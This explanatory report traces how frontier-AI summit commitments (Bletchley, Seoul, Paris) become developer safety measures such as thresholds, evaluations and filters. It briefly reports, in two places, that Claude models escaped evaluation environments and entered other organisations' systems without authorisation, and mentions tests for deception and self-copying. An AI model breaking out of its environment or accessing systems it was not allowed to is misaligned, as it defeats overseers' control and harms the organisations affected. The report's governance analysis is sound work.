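# Turning international commitments on frontier AI risk into safety measures inside AI developers

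## What makes a commitment a working safety measure

Since 2023, governments have tried to get the companies that build the most capable AI models to adopt concrete safety measures, mostly by persuasion, using summits, joint declarations and voluntary pledges. A commitment changes nothing inside a company until people there turn it into tests, rules and assigned work, and much of the difficulty of the past three years has been in doing that.

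The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short guide to the first of the summits, described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. The pledges that companies signed in Seoul the following year left "today's" out of the definition. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) noted that the frontier therefore moves as models improve. A developer is an organisation that trains frontier models and decides on their release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A commitment is a public promise by a government or a developer, whether or not it is backed by law.

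*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "risk mitigation" only for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. This excludes risk transfer, such as insurance, which shifts the cost of a harm without reducing the harm itself. A risk-mitigation measure is therefore something a developer does, under stated conditions, to make a harm less likely or less severe. It usually involves a safeguard, which is a technical or organisational barrier. Technical safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which are in effect the model itself). An organisational safeguard might be a rule that two people must approve a release. Developers set out these measures in a safety framework, a published policy that links test results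 to safeguards and release decisions.

Diplomacy on frontier AI has focused mainly on two groups of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using a model to do harm, for instance in a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control means systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 also want evaluations to cover malicious use and loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

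The two groups need different safeguards. A filter on customers' requests may hinder someone who wants to make a poison, but it does nothing about a model that gets out of a test environment before any customer has used it. This has already happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four cases, all reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. To guard against such escapes, a developer needs isolation, monitoring and a way to shut the model down.

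### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so developers set thresholds to decide which models need the strictest ones. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, found by testing, at which stated safeguards become necessary. An example would be the ability to guide a beginner through producing a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, combining its likelihood and severity, above which a risk is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues give a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

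Older industries fill in such templates with specific numbers. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation authorities want the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing kept below 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

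The harm a model causes depends on its abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. A very able model that never leaves the laboratory may pose less misuse risk than a weaker one that anybody can download. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues consider thresholds based on risk more principled than thresholds based on ability. But they concede that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and that a company which must show a low estimate has a reason to produce one. They therefore propose that a company first state how much risk it would accept. The company then models how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and uses that level as its everyday trigger.

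Developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead of stating how much risk they would accept, and Ziosi and colleagues found that this was still the case in 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI partial credit on this point. The company had defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running into hundreds of billions of dollars, but it had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition. Without the link, an outsider cannot tell how much danger OpenAI would accept from a model that falls just short of a threshold.

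Legislators have also used a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) pose systemic risk. Training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination.

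### Five questions to put to a commitment

Operationalising a commitment means specifying it fully enough that staff can carry it out and an outsider can tell whether they did. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a practical test for thresholds, which is that several evaluators with access to the same resources should agree on whether a given model has crossed the line. The companies that signed in Seoul accepted a similar standard. The text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, ends with "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

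A threshold is only one part of a measure. Five questions cover the whole:

1. Who must act? "The industry" is a poor answer, a company is a better one, and a particular post within the company is better still.
2. What triggers the duty? It may be a date, a test result, a planned release or an incident.
3. What must that person or company do?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows if the developer does not do it?

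The fourth question is about verification, meaning that someone other than the developer checks that a measure is in place and works. The fifth is about enforcement, an authority's power to compel the measure or penalize the developer for not having it. Either can exist without the other. For example, an auditor may discover that a filter fails but have no power beyond writing a report, and a regulator that can impose heavy fines may lack the access to a model it needs to tell whether a fine is due.

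Verification also varies widely in strength. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope of the work and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. They add that assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, while developers worry that deeper access could lead to theft and disclosure. The strength of a pledge of "independent evaluation" therefore depends on who picks the evaluator, how much of the system the evaluator can examine and who decides what is published. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

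The Seoul accord is a voluntary promise. A company can rewrite such a promise, and breaking it damages its reputation at most, unless another rule applies. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly. A legal duty stays in force even if the company changes its mind. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents.

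Whether a commitment is legally binding does not determine how precise it is. The AI Act also requires risk-management measures for these models to be "proportionate to the risks", and no engineer can build anything from that phrase alone. A voluntary safety framework may specify the test, the score and the safeguard. Legal force matters mainly for the fifth question, and a commitment can do well on the first three without it.

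### An invented example: from a promise to a filter

Suppose a developer announces, "We will prevent biological misuse." Its staff cannot carry out this commitment because nobody has decided which misuse counts or what would show that prevention had failed.

They begin with an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. They pick one scenario, in which a person without laboratory training uses the model to get workable instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen. Volunteers without laboratory training then each write a plan for growing a harmless stand-in organism. All of them have the internet, and half also have the model with its safeguards switched off. Specialists who do not know which volunteers had the model mark each plan as workable or not. With thirty people in each group, a gap of ten percentage points would be three plans, which could easily happen by chance, so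 the company recruits two hundred for each group.

The baseline for measuring a new model's added risk also matters. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers who compare a new model with their own previous model or a competitor's. Each model then appears to add little risk, even as the total risk grows. The invented company always uses the internet alone as its baseline.

The safety team judges that the danger becomes unacceptable once workable plans are 20 percentage points more common among volunteers with the model than among those without it. It sets the trigger at 10 points because the volunteers may not bring out everything the model can do, and because the model may become more capable after the test, when engineers connect it to new tools. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for much the same reasons. The study takes place before any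 release outside the company and again after every major update. If the gap reaches 10 points, the company keeps the model internal until a filter is working.

The filter is a second, smaller model that reads each request and draft answer and blocks any that would help someone produce a listed pathogen. To pass, it must block at least 95% of the harmful requests in a test set that outside biologists wrote and the filter's builders have never seen.

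The measure also needs an owner. The company gives the job to its head of safeguards, who signs off each release and may hold one back. A chief executive who wants to overrule that decision must give the board written reasons. Finally, the measure needs a record. For every release, the head of safeguards files the versions of the model and the filter, the results of both tests, any exceptions and the signature, and the company keeps the file for five years.

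Staff can carry this out because they know who has to act, when, and what that person has to do. It is still unclear who checks the work, since the file stays in the company's own archive. The company could fix this by giving the file, and access to the model, to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It is harder for the company to ensure that a breach has consequences. If the head of safeguards skips the study and the board does not mind, only an authority with power over the company can impose a penalty.

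Then there is the 95%, which sounds reassuring. Suppose that someone makes ten harmful requests and that the filter has a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%. At fourteen attempts it passes one half. To keep the ten-attempt figure below 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.9% of single requests.

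Real attempts are not independent. The formula overestimates the chance of success for someone who resends the same blocked request and underestimates it for someone who learns from each refusal. If the company also suspends an account after three blocked requests, the chance that an attacker with one account gets anything through falls to about 14% (1 − 0.95^3). Four accounts allow twelve attempts, which raises the chance to 46%.

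The figure also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and block roughly 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests that staff review would be harmful. A usable requirement therefore specifies how many attempts the testers may make, how skilled they are, and how many legitimate requests the filter may block. Even then, it measures how well the filter works and not the risk of an attack, because someone who gets one harmful answer would still have much to do before they had a weapon.

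### The main events, 2023 to 2026

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union were represented at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a statement to the UK Parliament on the summit's results, the British government also reported the launch of the world's first AI Safety Institute. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The third summit, renamed the AI Action Summit, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, complained that it had turned from safety to investment. Neither the United States nor Britain signed its statement. The European Union's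 code of practice for general-purpose AI followed later in 2025. Political leaders and heads of AI companies met at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, backed by six countries and ten AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

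## The Bletchley summit of 2023: how governments chose the subjects for joint work

Britain published its aims for the Bletchley summit on 4 September 2023, two months before the meeting. There were five objectives:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
2. a process for continuing international work on frontier safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
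3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas in which countries could do safety research together, including the evaluation of models and new standards;
5. a showcase of how safe development would let people everywhere use AI for good.

In the same announcement, the UK government promised further discussions on "how to operationalise risk-mitigation measures at frontier AI organisations". It also promised an "assessment of the most important areas for international collaboration" and a roadmap for longer-term action. The wording suggests that officials expected the two-day summit only to start this work.

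### Two groups of risk out of many

AI safety had no agreed definition in 2023. In its short guide to the summit, the UK government used the term broadly to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms. The summit's agenda was much narrower, focusing on misuse and loss of control of frontier models and a few single-task systems with dangerous abilities.

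British officials acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate against people and automate jobs on a large scale, but argued that other forums were already dealing with those harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process all had work under way, and individual countries were writing their own rules. The officials saw misuse and loss of control as newer problems that urgently needed a separate international conversation. Their argument for dividing the work this way holds only if the other forums deal with the harms left to them.

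The guide further narrowed misuse to that "by non-state actors". Governments' own potential uses of AI were largely excluded, and military use came up only in passing. This probably made it easier to bring rival governments together. The US and Chinese governments both want to stop a terrorist group from using a model to make a pathogen, but each would like its own armed forces to have the better AI.

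### How Britain gathered views

The government held some consultations before it published the objectives, including a roundtable with civil society groups, but most of the outside discussion came afterwards. In October it held four official workshops with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the industry association techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The Turing workshop covered British strengths in AI safety and opportunities for international collaboration. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* describes its event, on AI for the public good, as a private roundtable. Other meetings brought the total to 24. The people who attended could influence the discussion of the five objectives but came too late to choose them.

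It is also hard to tell how much support any one view had. In its summary of the 24 events, the UK government cautioned that participants did not have to give evidence for their claims, that nobody tested for consensus, and that a point in the summary might come from a single person. Participants broadly accepted the frontier risks on the agenda and added deepfakes, fraud, lost jobs and discrimination. UK officials took the range of opinions and the uncertainty many people admitted to as a sign that governments needed a single assessment of the world's evidence.

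Britain planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. About 150 representatives came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain also supplied much of the evidence they considered. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that attendees saw demonstrations by Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team, and had a British discussion paper on frontier risks. They then agreed that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were particularly pressing. Their agreement is weaker support for the choice of subjects than if they had begun with an open list.

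Most of the detailed discussion took place in roundtables. Britain published a page of points from each, after discussing them with the roundtable's chair, and stated that they were not British policy. The participants did not negotiate or vote on the text. Where they disagreed, the summaries mention a "debate" but do not identify which governments or companies held which view.

### What the roundtables concluded

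The first day had eight roundtables, four on types of risk and four on what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do. The points from all eight appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

The roundtable on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that models of GPT-4's generation made it "slightly easier" for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. It expected the danger to grow. The roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted developers to test new models rigorously and in secure conditions. It also worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw such a model after its release. Openness also benefits research, and the group left the question of how to weigh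 those benefits against the risks for later discussion.

Participants in the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, made the most far-reaching suggestion of the day. They thought the systems of 2023 were relatively easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. They saw no existential risk in current models but lacked enough evidence to rule it out in future ones. They suggested that it might be suitable to restrict "some aspects of frontier AI development", or even pause them, while safety research continued.

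They added that a pause would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting round it. The published points do not specify which aspects of development would stop, what would trigger the pause, how long it would last or who would check compliance. The summit's roundtable on developers reported a continuing debate over how far companies should scale up their models' capabilities and whether such scaling was inevitable. Its participants agreed only that the world had to prepare for the risks.

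Teo's group also held that some decisions should never be handed to an AI system. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, presents this as a firm outcome, in which delegates "resolved to define" a set of such decisions. The roundtable's own points are weaker, because they were written without naming any such decision or saying who should draw up the list.

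The roundtable on developers, chaired by British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, came closest to addressing how to put safety measures into practice. Topics included risk thresholds, risk assessments and advance commitments to specific mitigations. The participants credited the companies with significant progress on safety policies but wanted better ones within "months, not years". They regarded company policies as a baseline that could not replace government standards and regulation. They also considered strong cybersecurity a basic requirement and wanted trusted outsiders, such as the new AI safety institutes, to supply standardised benchmarks. The group set no threshold and described no safeguard in detail. The scientists' roundtable, led by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, added that companies selling AI should still have to prove it is safe, while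 scientists design the tests.

Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, chaired the roundtable on international collaboration. It produced three priorities for the following year:

- a shared understanding of what frontier systems can do and of the risks they present;
- a coordinated approach to safety research and to the evaluation of models;
- partnerships to spread the benefits of AI and narrow global inequalities.

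This is at least the first version of the assessment that Britain promised in September. The published points include no criteria for choosing these subjects over others.

Participants still raised the subjects that Britain had left to other forums. A roundtable on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute, called the societal risks of known frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Other participants used the word "existential" only for machines that might escape control. On the second day, some ministers raised deepfakes and the many elections due in 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the companion set of points for that day, calls for governments and industry to act together quickly on these issues.

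The participants also put off more ambitious policies until later summits, and these were more specific than anything the governments signed. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers might have to prove some models safe before releasing them, that governments should begin testing early in a training run, and that regulators could limit how often a system may fail, using measurements that others can reproduce. According to the UK government, the participants agreed on the need for common international safety standards that scientists can measure.

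### What the Declaration asks of developers

In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, the governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be as transparent and accountable as the context warrants about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities.

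The Declaration only partly answers the five questions in the previous section. Developers must act, but the Declaration names none of them, and no company signed it. No date, test result or planned release triggers a duty. Testing and evaluation are recognisable tasks, but a developer could run one easy test and claim to have done both. Nobody has to check the work, and the Declaration states no consequence for a developer that ignores it.

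The governments adopted a two-part agenda for themselves. They would identify safety risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. They would also develop policies in their own countries, which, according to the UK government's text of the Declaration, "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The Declaration also mentions bias, privacy and human rights, but as matters for existing forums.

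A more precise text would probably have had fewer signatories. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank valued the Declaration mainly because China's participation gave the two sides a common language for discussing shared interests. He also reported that a policymaker familiar with the various AI dialogues did not expect binding international rules soon. Smaller groups produced more concrete steps, including a plan for governments to test new models.

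### Agreeing on the evidence first

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government set out the mandate in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). A group of academics would summarise existing research and identify priorities for more. A panel of country representatives would advise them, and the British government would provide a secretariat. The report would contain no new research and no policy or regulatory recommendations.

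Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for governments to take part. Governments that disagree about regulating AI may disagree about a fact, such as whether a model can help a beginner grow a pathogen, or they may agree on the fact but differ over how much risk to accept or what a rule would cost their companies. Because the report covers only the facts, a government can nominate an expert without implying that it will accept any particular rule. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, as the inspiration.

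An interim version appeared in May 2024, with contributions from 30 countries, including the United States and China, and from the European Union and the UN. Bengio has chaired the series since then under the title *International AI Safety Report*, with a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Because the reports summarise existing research, they cannot settle questions that nobody has studied or whose answers lie in a company's unpublished tests. Agreement that a risk is serious also does not establish what developers should do about it in practice.

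### What two researchers had proposed

Outside researchers had suggested subjects for the summit before Britain published its own. One early proposal came from Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which drew on a workshop at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It dates from 10 July 2023, according to *On the UK Summit*, a later essay about the event. They grouped the possible outcomes into six kinds:

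- joint statements and commitments by states;
- the beginnings of new international institutions;
- wider use of British policy ideas;
- commitments from AI companies;
- better public and official understanding of the risks;
- a promise to hold further summits.

Bletchley made some progress under most of these headings, but the least under company commitments. Garfinkel and Heim had suggested that companies might promise to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, or to pause development temporarily if a model produced certain evaluation results. The roundtable's version of a pause had no such trigger. The companies at Bletchley agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and seven had published safety policies shortly before the summit, but the chair's summary records no joint promise on spending or pausing. Garfinkel and Heim had explained that such promises need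 government pressure because a company that accepts costly limits alone may lose business to competitors, and the law restricts how far companies may coordinate.

They gave the most space to whether to invite China. Several workshop participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include it, since the OECD and the G7 would leave it out and the UN might make little progress. China would also be more willing to accept rules it had helped to write, and its own AI policy was still unsettled. Export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay its ability to build dangerous models. One participant objected that China's presence could put off other guests, lead to more disputes and make people speak less freely. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller side meetings could partly solve these problems.

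Britain did more or less what they described. China attended, signed the Declaration and joined in supporting the scientific report, and a Chinese scientist chaired a roundtable. The next day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met company executives to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

### Criteria for cooperation between rivals

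The split between shared science for everyone and testing among friends fits an analysis that appeared two years later. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out four risks that a government takes when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere. Safety research sometimes does this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements steer a model's behaviour, improved performance as well as safety.
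- It may strengthen the rival's AI in particular.
- It may expose sensitive information about weapons, infrastructure or other strategic technology.
- It may give someone an opening for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Cold War governments faced the same kind of choice. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

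A shared protocol does well on these criteria. If two rival governments drafted a common procedure for what a developer does when a model crosses a capability threshold, they would mostly be writing down practices that both already know, so neither side's models would improve much. They could leave out sensitive details, such as how a company protects its weights. Neither side would need access to the other's systems, so neither would gain a chance to sabotage them. Bucknall and colleagues think the main danger is that states and companies will push for standards that favour themselves. They mention Chinese actors who promoted international telecommunications standards and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, but regard such misuse as the exception.

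Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is a poor subject for joint work between rival governments. Specialists can't write a good test without knowing which steps defeat amateurs and what would get an amateur past them, so each government would reveal to its rival part of what it knows about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues identify this kind of leakage as a problem for evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. They see a similar problem with cyberattacks, because estimating the danger to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. Access to an unreleased model would add further risks, since a dishonest partner could copy what it learned or misuse the shared tools.

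Overall, they judge that rivals can work together more easily on protocols and verification methods than on shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they add that governments need not avoid the harder areas. Verification here means technical ways of checking a claim, such as one about how much computing power a developer used in a training run. A rival might build a backdoor into a checking system to fake its own compliance, so they propose developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

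Not everyone puts evaluations among the hard cases. After a workshop it held in Singapore with the AI Verify Foundation, Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, reported that joint development of open assessment suites seemed "particularly promising". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an assessment suite can consist of general software for running tests. Bucknall and colleagues think that platforms such as the British institute's *Inspect* probably expose nothing sensitive. Rivals could share such software and still keep their test questions about pathogens secret.

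By these criteria, a shared understanding of capabilities and risks, the first priority from Cuéllar's roundtable, suited the whole group at Bletchley because the scientific report uses existing research. Coordinated evaluation suited only part of the group. The criteria cover only the risks of cooperation, since Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to measure its benefits. For example, two governments could safely agree on a common definition of an "AI incident" without preventing any incidents.

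### Too narrow, and too close to industry?

More than 100 civil society organisations called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Britain's Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter (Connected by Data, *Data Policy Digest*, 2023). According to nen.press' *Experts convene for day one of first global AI Safety Summit*, the signatories objected that a "closed door event" concentrated on speculative risks and neglected harms AI was already causing. They also complained that large technology companies dominated the summit, while the workers and communities most affected had little part in it.

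The government had reasonable grounds for its choice of risks. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, said in the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that the summit focused on frontier models "very deliberately", because they were the most capable and greater capability could bring greater risk. The chair's summary adds that work on frontier risks does not rule out work on existing harms, and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would also examine bias and misinformation. CSIS found broad agreement, with a few notable exceptions, that the summit's themes belonged on the agenda. Anthropic has since reported escapes from test environments, which also make loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation. However, people whom an automated system wrongly turns down for a job still depend on the other forums for help.

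The complaint about industry is harder to answer. Developers had to be present, since the aim was to change what they do and they know most about their own models. But this does not explain why the people affected by AI had so much less say, and Britain's 24 other events only partly made up for it. An Oxford academic who called Bletchley "a good start" still wanted a broader conversation that the existing tech giants could not capture (University of Oxford, 2023). Critics could also point to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to company practices issued the week before the summit to inform the talks on measures for developers. It said of these practices that companies themselves would be "best placed to determine their applicability".

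## The British guide of 2023: a first list of measures for developers

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit. Officials described it as the world's first overview of safety processes for frontier AI. Its 42 practices are far more specific than anything in the Declaration. They fall under nine processes:

1. responsible capability scaling: deciding in advance which levels of risk call for which safeguards, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready;
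2. model evaluations and red teaming: measuring what a model can do, and attacking it as an adversary would;
3. model reporting and information sharing: telling governments, other developers and the public about models, risks and incidents;
4. security controls, including securing model weights;
5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities, so that outsiders can alert the developer to flaws;
6. identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks;
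7. research on the risks of AI;
8. preventing and monitoring misuse, for example with filters and limits on suspicious accounts;
9. data input controls and audits: checking training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities.

The second to seventh processes match promises that leading companies had already made in July 2023. Capability scaling also had a precedent in industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the company's policy to 19 September and highlights its commitment to pause scaling or delay releases when its safety procedures fall behind. So the government was partly writing down what some developers already did, along with ideas from academics and civil society groups. It also showed the companies the document before publishing it.

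### Capability scaling

Under the first process, a developer assesses a model's risks before training as well as before release, because a dangerous model can do harm if it is leaked or stolen. The developer sets "risk thresholds", which in the guide means assessment results that trigger particular safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer assesses the remaining risk in case they are too weak. If a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are missing, the developer pauses training or reduces access. Customers should know beforehand that this could happen. Officials also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds as a safety margin.

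The guide calls for thresholds on which several observers would agree, but its example is a model that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud", and two observers could easily disagree about "significantly". The guide gives no numerical threshold for any risk. Officials acknowledged that predefined tests would probably miss some dangers, so they invited developers to consider expert forecasts and unexpected observations too. This is sensible, but it leaves developers to make some of the decisions that a threshold is supposed to settle in advance.

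The guide also leaves it unclear who decides. It only suggests that the board might approve the policy and that named individuals might answer for key decisions. Developers would inform "relevant government authorities" when a model met a threshold and again before release, but the guide sets no deadline for either report. Officials admitted that governments were still working out which institutions these authorities should be.

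### Evaluation and red teaming

The government suggested testing at four stages. Before training, a developer would study earlier or similar models to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. It would then test the new model during training, before release, and regularly afterwards. The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, deceive people, or copy itself to other computers and run there. They would also cover social harms such as bias.

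The guide's most practical advice is to let outside evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) and test a version without its safeguards. Anyone who stole the model or downloaded an open one could fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, so testing only the finished product would miss those dangers. Evaluators should also see the other parts of the deployed system, including its filters, because the way the parts work together may create a weakness. To prevent theft, evaluators would normally work through an interface that does not let them copy the model.

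The guide recommends "sufficient time" for this work but doesn't define it, so a developer could allow a weekend or three months. It advises developers to limit conflicts of interest as far as practical, but doesn't specify who should choose or pay the evaluators. It recommends that evaluators be free to discuss their results, except for proprietary information and anything that would harm competition. A developer that disliked a result could probably use one of those exceptions to restrict discussion of it. The guide also doesn't set a score at which a developer should stop a release.

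### Security of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and account bans have no effect. The title of the fourth process mentions securing model weights, but most of the process is ordinary good practice in computer security. Under this process, developers should know which assets they hold, control who can reach them, check their suppliers and be able to restore a safe version after a break-in. They should record the inputs to their systems, since some attacks rely on repeated queries. They should also screen staff who have access and make a board member responsible for security. For some models, these protections may need to be in place before even the company's own staff use the model.

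The guide's main omission is that it does not specify how capable an attacker a developer should be able to withstand. Controls that stop a criminal gang may fail against an intelligence service that can recruit an employee. Officials mentioned hostile states among the possible threats but left each company to identify the threats it faces and choose "proportionate" protection. The guide sets no limit on how many people may copy the weights. It advises security testing before release but does not define what counts as passing.

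### A menu, and how the companies answered it

Officials called the document a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations. They did not recommend any particular combination of practices and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. They also meant it as a companion for readers of the companies' own policies. Of the five questions, the document answers only the third, what a developer should do, in detail. Developers set the triggers themselves, outside checks are optional, and a company faces no consequences for ignoring the whole list. The document mentions few time periods, and one of them is only an example of how often companies might update governments on their internal governance, every 12 months.

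Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked the companies in September to outline their policies in the nine areas. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on the same day as the guide, and the UK government's list also includes a late addition from Inflection. At least one company had answered well before the guide came out, since Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* repeats answers from a letter of 5 October.

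Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the first six companies' policies with the 42 practices in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Fifteen people took part, including researchers in AI safety, regulation and forecasting. For each practice, a company got two points if its policy met the practice, one if it "maybe" did and none if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score.

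| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Data controls: it seems to have read the question as being about user data only |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling: policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling: policy not yet published |
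| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting: no mention of model cards (summaries of a model's properties) and no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Weight security and misuse monitoring, both tied to its support for open models |

The percentages are less exact than they look. A "maybe" earned half marks, so when the reviewers concluded that no company met more than 82% of the practices, they were reporting a share of points, not of practices met. Anthropic's 82% corresponds to about 69 points, which it could have reached by clearly meeting anywhere from 27 to 34 practices. A company with 42 "maybes" would have scored 50%, ahead of Meta. The gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI was about one point. All practices also counted equally, so exploring a database of AI-generated content was worth as much as preparing to pause a dangerous training run.

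None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine training data, or that of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a misuse emergency. It is hard to imagine an AI company failing to "Conduct research to advance AI safety". All six met this practice, which led Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues to suspect that its wording was too broad.

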